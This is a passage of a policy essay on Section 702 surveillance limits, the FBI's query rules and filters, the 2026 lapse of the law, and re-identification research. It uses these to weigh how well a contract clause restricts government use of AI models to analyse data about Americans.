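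An American's messages can end up in the database without anyone making a mistake. In the example of the engineer in Karachi, the NSA collects what his cousin writes to him, but not what she writes to anyone else. Officials may well want such messages. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court described terrorists' communications with people inside the United States as at least as important as their communications with each other. An agency can therefore hope in a general way to read Americans' messages and still collect them "incidentally".

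### What an agency may not intentionally do

Section 702 began with four limits that depend on intent, and Congress added a fifth in 2018. Under the original four, the government may not, in collecting communications, intentionally:

- target anyone known at the time to be in the United States;
- target someone abroad if the purpose is to target "a particular, known person" in the United States;
- target a U.S. person who is abroad;
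- acquire a communication when everyone sending or receiving it is "known at the time of the acquisition" to be in the United States.

The first limit protects more people than OpenAI's clause does because it covers everyone in the United States, including foreign students who are neither U.S. persons nor U.S. nationals.

The second is the ban on reverse targeting, which means targeting a foreigner as a pretext for reaching someone in the United States. The ban is narrow. Suppose an analyst targets the Karachi engineer because he writes to many Americans and the analyst wants to know who they are. This isn't reverse targeting, because the analyst has no particular American in mind. It is also unclear whether the ban applies when an analyst wants both the engineer's messages and the cousin's, since the statute refers to "the purpose" of an acquisition as if there were only one.

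Three of the original four limits concern whom the agency targets. The fourth concerns what it collects, and was the one at issue in 2011. The fifth concerns the collection of messages that merely mention a target, a practice that came up in the same case.

### The messages the NSA did not mean to collect

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, by Judge John Bates, recounts that on 2 May the government told the court for the first time that the NSA's backbone devices collected whole internet "transactions" rather than individual messages. A transaction is a set of data packets that a computer can assemble into something readable. It may hold one message or several, as when a webmail page loads a batch of emails together. If a selector appeared anywhere in a transaction, the devices collected all of it, because they could not separate out the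 relevant message.

The NSA had been doing this since before the court first approved a Section 702 certification in 2008. Judge Bates noted that the government had now disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme three times in less than three years.

Wholly domestic messages, sent between people in the United States, got into the database in two ways. Some were bundled with other messages, and others were single messages that mentioned a selector. For example, if someone in Texas sent the engineer's email address to a friend in Ohio, and the message happened to travel through a foreign server, the devices could collect it. Messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from the target are called "abouts" communications.

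Nobody knew how common this was, so NSA staff manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 of the roughly 13.25 million transactions that the agency had collected from the backbone in six months. The sample contained 5,081 bundles, ten of which included at least one wholly domestic message. This implied 2,000 to 10,000 such bundles a year across the whole collection. The NSA did not check the single-message transactions in the same way, but argued that the proportion of domestic messages among them should be no higher. Judge Bates applied that proportion, 10 in 5,081 or about 0.2 per cent, to the 11.9 million single-message transactions and got about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year.

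Adding the two upper figures gives 56,000, the number that The Japan Times (2013) and other newspapers reported after officials declassified the opinion. It is an upper estimate based on the NSA's assumption about the highest likely rate. The judge's formal finding was "tens of thousands" a year. He thought the true number might be slightly higher, since the NSA could not tell whether another 224 bundles in the sample contained domestic messages.

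He also estimated how many bundles contained messages from people with no connection to a target. The number depended on whose account activity had produced each bundle.

| Account user | Bundles a year | What the judge presumed about the contents |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 300,000 to 400,000 | All the messages are to or from the target |
| A non-target in the United States | 7,000 to 8,000 | Most are with other people in the United States |
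| A non-target abroad | At least 1.3 million | Most are between foreigners, but if only 1 per cent of bundles held one message involving an American, that would be over 10,000 messages |
| Someone the NSA could not identify or locate | 97,000 to 140,000 | No safe presumption, but probably a substantial addition |

### How the judge read "intentionally"

The government argued that the NSA was not acquiring domestic messages "intentionally", because it did not want them and had installed technical measures to keep them out. Judge Bates disagreed, because those measures had not malfunctioned and the devices were collecting any transaction that mentioned a selector, as the NSA had designed them to do. The government also argued that an acquisition retroactively became unintentional if an analyst later discovered that the message was domestic. The judge replied that only the intention at the time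 of acquisition counted, a point the government had conceded at the hearing.

He wrote that after the sample there was "no question" that the NSA was knowingly acquiring domestic messages. Citing the *Restatement of Torts*, the federal judge gave "intentionally" in a surveillance statute its broader meaning, which includes knowledge. If a court read OpenAI's clause the same way, an office that knew its summaries regularly profiled Americans could not call the profiles unintentional. Case C would then be a breach, assuming the summaries count as surveillance.

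The NSA still won on this point because of the words "known at the time of the acquisition", which Judge Bates applied to each message separately. The NSA was certain to collect thousands of domestic messages, but its devices could not tell where the parties to any given message were, so it never knew, when collecting a particular message, that the message was domestic. The judge said that the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of the limit, but he found that its targeting procedures complied with the statute.

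OpenAI's published clause has no phrase like "known at the time", which removes one possible excuse. The department might still argue that "of U.S. persons" requires somebody to know that the person in a particular output is American.

Judge Bates also had to decide whether the NSA was targeting only the people it said it was targeting. He accepted the government's statement that it took each transaction solely because of the selector, relying on a legal presumption that officials act properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. He did so even though he complained in the same opinion about a third misrepresentation. If even he took the agency's word about its purpose, a company would struggle to prove that a customer had a forbidden purpose.

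### Where the NSA lost

The NSA lost on two requirements that do not depend on intent. The first was minimization, which has separate standards for acquiring, keeping and sharing information about Americans. Judge Bates approved the acquisition rules because the NSA had no technical means of collecting less. He approved the sharing rules because the agency had promised strict limits, including not using an American's message that had no link to a target unless there was an immediate threat to someone's life.

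The judge rejected the rules on keeping the data. The NSA proposed to put a warning banner on analysts' screens and have them check a message before using it. If an analyst recognised a domestic message, the agency would delete the whole bundle. Otherwise the bundle would stay in the database for at least five years, with no label to warn the next analyst that it might contain strangers' emails. He thought this "tends to maximize" what the agency kept. He suggested that the NSA could label the bundles, delete them sooner, or restrict them to specially trained analysts.

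The second was the Fourth Amendment. The FISA Court had held that this kind of foreign intelligence collection needs no warrant but must still be reasonable, which depends on weighing the intrusion against the government's need. The government pointed out that the protected messages were a tiny share of the more than 26 million transactions it collected from the backbone each year. Judge Bates accepted that but held that the absolute number also mattered, and that tens of thousands was "a very large number". He also accepted that the NSA collected these messages incidentally, but held that this did not automatically make the collection reasonable. Earlier decisions approving incidental collection had involved people in contact with a target, and these people were not. He held that the procedures, as applied to bundles from anyone not known to be a target, violated the Fourth Amendment.

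He gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop collecting those bundles. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court later approved amended rules that required analysts to document their checks before using a message and shortened the time the NSA could keep the data. According to PCLOB, the government stopped "abouts" collection in 2017. Congress restricted it in 2018, through the fifth limit, and banned it outright in 2024. Like the other limits, the ban contains the word "intentionally", but it works much like an act-based rule, which prohibits a defined operation whatever the agency hopes to learn from it.

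### How many Americans are in the database?

According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the agencies targeted about 349,823 foreigners in 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence described the latest rise as consistent with increases in earlier years.

The government has never published the number of Americans whose messages it collected while targeting foreigners. In 2012 Senator Wyden asked the intelligence agencies' inspector general for an estimate and was told that producing one would itself violate Americans' privacy, because analysts would have to examine messages they would otherwise leave alone. Counting is also difficult because an email address does not show its owner's citizenship. The NSA's 2011 sample did not provide the number either. Reviewers were looking for wholly domestic messages, so they stopped analysing a message once they found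 that one party was abroad, and an American at the other end would not have been counted.

These difficulties are real, but the 2011 review shows that they can be overcome. The NSA had its results by mid-August, a little over three months after the court began asking questions. An estimate of how many messages involve someone in the United States would have a margin of error, but the court was able to work with such an estimate in 2011.

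### Policing reverse targeting

Before the government tasks a selector, the agency proposing the target and the agency doing the targeting must both assess that all of the selector's known users are foreigners abroad. The Justice Department and ODNI then check compliance and publish a joint assessment for each six-month period.

These checks work best on factual questions, such as where an account's user lives. But reverse targeting depends on the analyst's motive, and the paperwork for targeting the Karachi engineer looks much the same whether the analyst is interested in him or in his cousin. A reviewer might become suspicious if every report from the engineer's account turned out to be about the cousin, but would notice this only by following what the agency did with the messages.

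Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found very few targeting errors of any kind. From June 2021 to November 2024, the NSA's compliance rate was at least 99.82 per cent and the FBI's at least 99.96 per cent. The staff concluded that the agencies overwhelmingly do not target Americans, "even inadvertently or mistakenly". As evidence of the programme's value, they reported that 63 per cent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information from the NSA.

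Each rate compares the number of compliance incidents in a period with the average number of selectors in use. The incidents include late paperwork as well as wrongly chosen targets. For scale, 0.18 per cent of 349,823 is about 630, although a target can have several selectors. The staff did not report reverse targeting separately in their account of these rates, so the rates don't show how often reviewers have found it. More importantly, incidental collection is lawful and doesn't count as an incident, so an agency could collect the messages of a million Americans and still have a compliance rate of 100 per cent.

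PCLOB's staff also produced the report without a vote by a quorum of the board. The board normally has five members, but President Trump removed its three Democrats in January 2025, and the report lists only one member, Beth Williams. The compliance rates come from the joint assessments and don't depend on who sits on the board, but the report's conclusion that the programme has "robust" privacy protections is a judgement, and a full board might have disagreed about it.

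The staff published their assessment on 2 April 2026, but it covered the procedures that the FISA Court had approved in 2025. The court had issued a new opinion on 17 March 2026, which remains secret. Wyden (2026) wrote in a June letter to colleagues that the opinion describes "serious abuses" of Section 702 that affect Americans' rights. According to The American Prospect (2026), the court ordered changes to tools that agencies use to search the data, so the abuses may have little to do with targeting. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued for the opinion's release. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law by withholding it.

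### The lapse in June 2026

Congress last renewed Section 702 in April 2024, for two years. In April 2026 the House rejected two proposed extensions because of Republican defections, then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. The renewal did not become law in time, and a 45-day stopgap followed, as described in Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law expired the next day.

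Collection did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force last until they expire, and that the FISA Court reportedly gave its latest one-year approval in March. The agencies can therefore continue collecting under the court's oversight until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many current targets would probably not meet that standard, since Section 702 requires only that they are likely to have useful information. In June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to look for alternatives and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap.

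As of early December 2026, Congress had not renewed the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants a vote before then because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms and have long sought a warrant requirement.

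The lapse also matters for a contract that defines permitted use by reference to FISA. If an executive order replaces Section 702, that section's limits on intentional targeting may no longer bind the agencies as law. The limits would still apply under the contract only if OpenAI is right that the contract incorporates the law as it stood at signing.

### How far the comparison with an AI contract goes

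The limits on targeting seem to have done much of what Congress wanted. As far as the published record shows, agencies rarely target Americans under Section 702. A similar rule in an AI contract would probably deter most analysts from asking for a profile of a named American, as in case A. The 2011 opinion is a warning about cases C and D, because the NSA complied with the intent limit while collecting tens of thousands of messages that Congress had meant to keep out.

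Under Section 702, an agency gets only the part of an American's life that involves a foreign target. That was one of PCLOB's reasons for concluding unanimously in 2014 that the programme would be a poor tool for monitoring political activists. A purchased file of phone locations has no such limit. It covers everyone who had the app, and a model can follow one woman through it from her home to a clinic and a union office. With purchased data, the ban on intentional surveillance therefore has to provide protection that Section 702 provides by design. Judge Bates considered a similar situation in a hypothetical example, writing that if the only way to get one target's messages were to collect everybody else's as well, that would raise "very serious Fourth Amendment concerns".

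The NSA escaped the fourth limit because its devices could not recognise a domestic message in time. An AI company that runs the model on its own servers has an advantage the FISA Court lacked, because it could check an answer before the analyst sees it and hold back a profile of a private person that nobody had asked for. The company or its customer would find it harder to say that nothing could be done, although the company would still often have to guess who was American.

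The FISA Court's advantage was its legal power to refuse approval, demand answers about the agency's methods and order it to stop. Even so, it learned about the bundles only because the government told it, three years after the court first approved the programme. OpenAI can end its contract, but the public does not know whether the company can require the department to hand over a sample of what analysts did with the model's answers. Without a sample like the NSA's, Judge Bates would have had no basis for finding that the agency knew what it was collecting.

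## What happened when agencies searched data collected incidentally?

Section 702's limits on intentional targeting apply when an agency collects messages. Once the emails of the Karachi engineer's cousin are in a government database, an analyst can search for them under separate rules. Using a model to analyze data an agency already holds is more like such a search than a wiretap, so the record of these searches is the nearest precedent for a rule about analysis.

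### Why an agency could search for an American it could not target

Agencies call a search of this data a *query*. Their procedures, which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board quotes, define it as using one or more terms, such as a phone number or a keyword, to retrieve Section 702 information they have not yet minimized. A *U.S. person query* uses a term "reasonably likely to identify one or more specific" U.S. persons, which can include companies.

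An agency may not target the cousin, but an analyst with a suitable reason may search the collected data for her email address and read what she wrote to the engineer. The government argues that a query collects nothing new and only finds messages the agency lawfully obtained by targeting somebody else.

To search the data, an analyst must have a specific factual basis for thinking the search is reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence. Until 2024 the FBI could also search purely for evidence of a crime. Its agents see only messages from targets relevant to the bureau's open national security investigations, about 3 per cent of all Section 702 targets in 2025.

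### The FBI's improper searches

The worst violations happened at the FBI, and the design of its computer systems caused many of them. When agents searched several databases at once, the system included Section 702 data unless they opted out, so many searched it without meaning to. A "batch job" let an agent run a long list of terms under a single justification. If two phone numbers in a batch of fifty did not meet the search standard, reviewers counted all fifty as violations. From 2019 to 2021, Justice Department reviewers found tens of thousands of improper queries from batch jobs.

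Congress also required agencies in 2018 to keep a record of every U.S. person term they searched, but the FBI's procedures did not separate those terms from the rest. Benger, Chertoff and colleagues (2019), in *Summary*, describe two opinions in which the FISA Court found the FBI's procedures inadequate and its appeals court agreed.

The FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches in 2020 and early 2021, according to press reports on a FISA Court opinion declassified in May 2023. *FISA Section 702* (2026), a fact sheet from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, lists people whom agents searched for without a proper basis over the years, including protesters across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

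Adam Klein, a former chairman of PCLOB, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2026 that there had not been "one documented case of intentional abuse" in nearly two decades. *Review and Reform* (Klein, 2026) classes the improper queries as unintentional compliance incidents. But whoever searched the donors' names did so deliberately, and such a search is unintentional only in that the agent misunderstood or misapplied the standard. On Klein's account, a rule against intentional abuse would have had no recorded violations in a period when the rule on queries had more than 278,000.

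### How the numbers fell

In the first half of 2021 the FBI ran 3,171,012 U.S. person queries. Nearly all came from a few huge batches in which one user looked for potential victims of a Russian cyber threat to critical infrastructure. That summer the bureau changed its system so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, and it began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 terms or more. The total fell to 223,041 in the second half of the year, although some of the drop would have happened anyway once the searches related to the Russian threat were over.

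In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which turned several of the FBI's own reforms into law and added others. Among its requirements for the FBI:

- A supervisor or an FBI lawyer must approve each U.S. person query in advance, except in emergencies. Searches for politicians and journalists need the deputy director's approval.
- The agent must write down the factual basis for the search before running it.
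- The Justice Department must audit every U.S. person query within 180 days.
- Agents may not search purely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.

The table gives the number of U.S. person search terms each year. The second column combines the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center.

| Year | FBI | Other three agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
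| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

PCLOB's staff reported that 98.5 per cent of the FBI's U.S. person queries complied with the rules between April and November 2024. In the year to April 2025 the figure was 98.66 per cent, and 99.3 per cent met the substantive standard, so about half the violations were purely procedural. Earlier rates are hard to compare because they came from samples of field offices. In one six-month period the violation rate was 5.29 per cent, largely because one analyst had misunderstood the procedures.

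These rules worked because computers can log each query. An auditor can see the search term, the date, the analyst's name and the written reason in the log, and does not have to guess at a motive, as someone checking for reverse targeting must. Once reviewers knew that batch jobs were causing most of the problems, the FBI could require a lawyer's approval to use the batch tool, and reviewers have found only a few improper queries from it since September 2023. When the FISA Court approved the new drug-trafficking category in 2025, it ordered the government to supply random samples of the queries, with the reasons for them and the results.

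Justice Department officials suggested that the drop also had costs, because paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline might be discouraging agents from running searches they ought to run. However, queries for politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organisations rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told PCLOB that it had not formally surveyed the reasons, but thought the rise reflected operational need and agents' growing familiarity with the rules.

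### Filters that did not count as searches

The fall in the FBI's numbers is reliable only if the FBI counted everything that worked like a query, and it did not.

If an agent searched the FBI's main system for the engineer's account, a menu called the *participants filter* could list the people who had corresponded with him. The drop-down version also showed how many times each person appeared in the results. Selecting the cousin brought up her messages. The filter had existed since 2014, before Congress first defined a query, and the FBI did not treat its use as a new search. Agents therefore needed no approval or written reason to use it, and the system did not record each use.

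The Justice Department noticed the problem during a field office review in August 2024. In February 2025 it concluded that selecting a participant in the filter was itself a query, with that person's account as the search term, and the FBI switched the filter off. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), released that September, adopts the same reasoning. The FBI has since rebuilt the filter so that every use triggers the usual prompts and is logged.

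PCLOB's staff think the privacy risk was probably minimal, since the filter almost always showed messages that the agent's first search had already retrieved. The Justice Department thought most of these searches, though not necessarily all, would have met the standard. But a good reason to read the engineer's messages does not automatically justify singling out his cousin and reading everything she wrote to him. The rules on U.S. person queries are meant to make an agent justify that step.

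The Brennan Center rightly argues that the FBI's true total for 2024 is unknown and "likely unknowable". But the missing searches do not by themselves explain the fall in the official total from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, because the filter was also in use in 2023. Agents may have used the filter more from April 2024, because logged searches then needed advance approval and clicks on the filter did not. In 2025, when the filter was off or logged for most of the year, the official total rose only to 7,413. This suggests that agents had not been making tens of thousands of hidden searches, unless the 2025 total is also incomplete.

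In its opinion of 17 March 2026, the FISA Court objected to filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use on raw Section 702 data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The opinion is still secret, and public knowledge of it comes from anonymous officials, letters and the administration's talking points for Congress. According to the talking points, the court thought the government's proposed approach "could present deficiencies". The American Prospect reported that the changes the court ordered are meant to make the filtering tools comply with the rules for queries about Americans. The Brennan Center, relying on newspaper reports, describes a second FBI tool, similar to the participants filter but this time apparently in use with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and the CIA reportedly had similar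 tools. Nobody has said publicly how many searches went through these tools or whom they concerned.

The government had until 16 April to fix the problem or appeal. The Justice Department chose to appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026), and the outcome does not appear to be public. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the opinion within 15 days, in a letter that Senator Wyden's office reproduced in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. Baratta (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the legal deadline for publication passed on 13 September.

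The FBI had a strict rule about queries, but it also had a tool that did much the same thing as a query under another name. That tool, the participants filter, was older than the rule, so it can't have been invented to get around it. If the Brennan Center's account is right, the FBI had less of an excuse for the second tool, because the Justice Department had already ruled on a similar one by then. Either way, a rule about an observable act works only as well as the act is defined, and stricter requirements make it more tempting to call the act something else. A contract that limited "searches" for Americans would have the same weakness if a customer could describe the model's work as sorting or summarising.

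### Is each search a new search under the Fourth Amendment?

If the Constitution required a separate justification for every query, agencies could not search data simply because they had collected it lawfully. The main case on this question is *United States v. Hasbajrami*. Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident living in Brooklyn, pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge and learned only later that the government had used Section 702 against him.

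In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit accepted the incidental collection of Hasbajrami's messages but held that querying them was a separate event that itself had to be reasonable. The government prefers to compare a query to a police officer looking again at something in the evidence locker. The judges thought this comparison did not hold when the store was vast and agents could search it on the mere chance of finding something about a particular person. They thought such a query began to resemble a general warrant, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment forbids. They did not know whether anyone had run such queries on Hasbajrami, so they sent the case back.

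The district judge, LaShann DeArcy Hall, ruled in December 2024 that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for Hasbajrami's communications. She still refused to exclude the evidence, because the agents had relied in good faith on the law as they understood it. The ruling first came out under seal, which is why the ACLU (2026) dates it to January 2025 and the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) dates it to February. The ACLU calls it the first ruling of its kind. Hasbajrami appealed, and the Second Circuit heard the case again on 28 April 2026.

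The FISA Court instead asks whether the programme as a whole is reasonable, including its rules on targeting, minimization and querying. It can therefore reject the procedures because of bad querying, as it did in 2018, but an individual search does not need a judge's approval. If the overall rules were sound, an agency could run a model over its stored messages every day without returning to a judge. Under the Second Circuit's approach, each run that looked for a particular American could need its own justification.

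### Should agents need a warrant?

The Brennan Center wants agents to get a warrant, or an equivalent order from the FISA Court, before they read Americans' messages collected under Section 702. PCLOB's majority recommended in 2023 that Congress require the FISA Court's approval for U.S. person queries. Two members dissented, including Beth Williams. A House amendment to require a warrant failed on a 212–212 tie in April 2024. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news report of 4 December, describes a warrant requirement as one of the two questions still dividing Congress over renewal.

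A narrower version of the idea has already failed. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2023 the FBI had never applied for one, though the government had reported a handful of cases in which it should have.

Klein's main objection to a warrant requirement is that queries help most early in an investigation, when agents are trying to find out whether a suspect has any link to a foreign threat and rarely have probable cause. He cites a plot that the FBI disclosed in 2024, in which a query connected someone in the United States to a foreign terrorist group. The suspect had already picked targets, and the bureau stopped the attack within weeks. Klein also points to the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, after which an inquiry faulted investigators for not searching a database to see whether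 the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki had answered the gunman's emails. Fort Hood is the weaker example because the government already held an email in which the gunman discussed when suicide bombing was acceptable, and investigators could have taken that to a judge.

He adds that many of the Americans concerned are victims of hacking or espionage whom the FBI wants to warn, and that the Supreme Court has never required a warrant to search a database the government created. Elizabeth Goitein and Hannah James of the Brennan Center, in a Just Security reply to another opponent of the warrant, argue that the programme's 18-year record does not support the claim that national security depends on these searches.

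Exceptions can deal with some of Klein's cases. The 2024 amendment exempted emergencies and searches to which the person had consented, which would cover a plot close to execution and many hacking victims. The hard case is someone who seems to be drifting towards violence when there is no emergency and agents have too little evidence for a warrant. If the law required a warrant only for reading the messages, an agent could still learn that the suspect had written to a known member of ISIS, and that might be enough to persuade a judge to issue one. Agents would still sometimes miss something under this rule, but Klein's position would let them read an American's private messages with only a supervisor's approval.

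### When a model does the reading

Very little is public about the use of AI tools on Section 702 data. PCLOB's 2026 report has no section on them, although the government has a longer classified version. Reporters described the tools in the March 2026 opinion as filters, and one of them, the participants filter, was an ordinary menu. OpenAI says the NSA cannot use its services without a new agreement, so the clause OpenAI published may not apply to this data.

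The definition of a query could leave a gap when analysts use AI models. Suppose an analyst asks a model what the engineer's messages reveal about his contacts. If the model searches the database for the cousin's address, it has run a U.S. person query by the Justice Department's 2025 reasoning, even though no human typed her address. But the model may instead work as in case C, reading everything that a search for the engineer's address returns and profiling each person he corresponds with. The only search term would be a foreigner's, so there may be no U.S. person query under the procedures' definition. The analyst would still get roughly what the participants filter offered, for every American in the file at once. The minimization rules would limit what the agency could keep and share, but nobody would have had to justify or approve profiling the cousin.

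The Justice Department told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) of anecdotal evidence that FBI staff were reading through Section 702 data themselves instead of running queries. PCLOB's staff remarked that this could be highly inefficient. Reading by hand is slow, which limits how many Americans an agent can learn about that way, but an AI model could read the same material in minutes.

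## How do separate harmless records identify a person?

An FBI agent who searches Section 702 data for an American usually starts with a name, an email address or a phone number. Much of the data that an agency can buy contains none of these. The phone trails in the naval office's file may carry only random codes, and how well OpenAI's clause protects the people who left them depends partly on whether the trails are "identifiable". Removing names doesn't always make records anonymous, though companies often say it does. Researchers have known since the 1990s that several facts that each fit thousands of people may together fit only one.

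The basic technique is *linkage*, matching two sets of records by the facts they share. Suppose a hospital file without names and a voter list both give sex, date of birth and postal code. If only one voter matches a hospital record, the record probably belongs to that voter. Linking a nameless record to the person it describes is called re-identification.

### Counting in bits

Information theory measures in *bits* how much each fact helps identify a person. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of people who fit. Singling out one of N people takes log₂ N bits, or about 28.3 bits for the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

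A fact with k equally common values supplies log₂ k bits:

| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 |
| Date of birth, for ages up to 78 | 78 × 365 = 28,470 | 14.8 |
| ZIP code (the US postal code) | about 41,000 | 15.3 |
| All three together | about 2.3 billion | 31.1 |

The three facts supply nearly 3 bits more than are needed to single out one American, so there are almost seven possible combinations for every American. Singling out someone in a smaller group takes fewer bits. If the naval office's file covers 10,000 phones, 13.3 bits are enough to pick out any one of them.

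Adding the bits together is inexact because people are not spread evenly over the values and the facts are not independent. Latanya Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) gives examples from the 1990 census. One New York ZIP code covered a university campus, and 4,666 of its 5,418 residents were between 19 and 24. Knowing that someone lived there already narrowed down their likely age, so their date of birth added less than 14.8 bits. A Chicago ZIP code consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65, so a younger person there was easy to single out.

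*Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, a post on a mathematics blog, allows for some of this unevenness and puts the total at 29.7 bits. That is still more than 28.3, but it is an average, and people in crowded places can be harder to identify. The 2000 census counted about 4,100 men aged 21 in the ZIP code of Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California. Each of them would share his sex, ZIP code and full date of birth with about eleven others.

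### How many Americans are unique?

Sweeney estimated that the combination of sex, date of birth and ZIP code was likely to be unique for 87 per cent of the US population in 1990, or 216 million of 248 million people. Golle (2006) repeated the exercise in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61 per cent for 1990 and 63 per cent for 2000.

Golle lacked the details of Sweeney's data and methods needed to explain the gap, but suspected that it came from the way the 1990 census tabulated ZIP codes. Sweeney's counting rule probably explains a good part of it. Sweeney divided the residents of each ZIP code into age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24, there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents in that band,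 Sweeney counted all of them as unique.

But people can share a birthday even when there are at least as many possible birthdays as people, and Golle's method allows for this. If n people have the same sex, ZIP code and birth year, and birthdays fall at random, the expected number who share their birthday with no one else in the group is n × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. For 365 people that is about 134, or 37 per cent, whereas Sweeney's rule could count all 365 as unique.

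The blog post *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* (2018) supports the higher figure with a quick estimate. An average ZIP code has about 9,330 residents, and there are 56,940 possible combinations of sex and birth date. If these combinations were distributed randomly among residents, about 85 per cent of residents would have one that no one else in their ZIP code had. However, most people live in ZIP codes that are larger than average. For a ZIP code with 30,000 residents, the same calculation gives only 59 per cent, which is close to Golle's result.

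The level of detail matters more than the choice between these estimates. Golle found that the combination of sex, ZIP code and *year* of birth was unique for only 0.2 per cent of people. The typical person under 50 was one of about 200 with the same combination.

To name someone who is unique in a file, an analyst needs a second list with names and the same facts. Sweeney bought such a list, the voter roll for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a later test on 579 volunteers in a genome project who had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42 per cent. The project confirmed that 97 per cent of the names were right, allowing for nicknames, while *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own laboratory, gives a range of 84 to 97 per cent. So for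 more than half of the volunteers, three precise facts did not lead to a name. An agency would probably do better, since it can buy fuller lists than a university researcher and already holds many of its own.

### Film ratings, phone trails and partial files

Demographic facts are a small part of what data brokers sell. They also sell records of behaviour, which identify people even more easily because hardly any two people have the same habits.

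In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations, and said it had removed all identifying information. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, simulated an attacker who knew a little about one subscriber's viewing, perhaps from a chat at work. They gave their algorithm a few ratings from a subscriber's record, with errors added, and checked whether it could find the record. The algorithm gave more weight to obscure films than to popular ones, and reported a match only if the best candidate scored much higher than the second best.

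Eight ratings were enough to single out 99 per cent of the records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68 per cent, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. For the other 32 per cent, those two ratings reduced the information an attacker still needed to pick one record out of 480,189 from about 19 bits to about 3.

Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the file with public reviews by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two very strong matches. They could not confirm the matches and presented them only as a proof of concept. They argued more generally that nobody can sort facts into identifying and harmless ones in advance, because any fact becomes an identifier once somebody knows it about the target. They called Netflix's division of its data into personal and non-personal information a "false dichotomy".

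The data in the naval case are phone trails. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location hourly and only to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Picking one person out of 1.5 million takes about 20.5 bits of information, so each point provided about as much information as the answers to five yes-or-no questions.

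The figure varies with the population. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of people in Shenzhen, China, where many phone users made few calls and so left fewer traces. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* used a statistical model to estimate the effect of dataset size and found that people are still at high risk of being identified in a file that covers a whole country.

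The four points must still come from another source, such as a card payment or a dated photograph. The naval office would need little outside information, because its model identified where each phone was overnight. That is usually a home address, which property records or a broker's list can link to a name.

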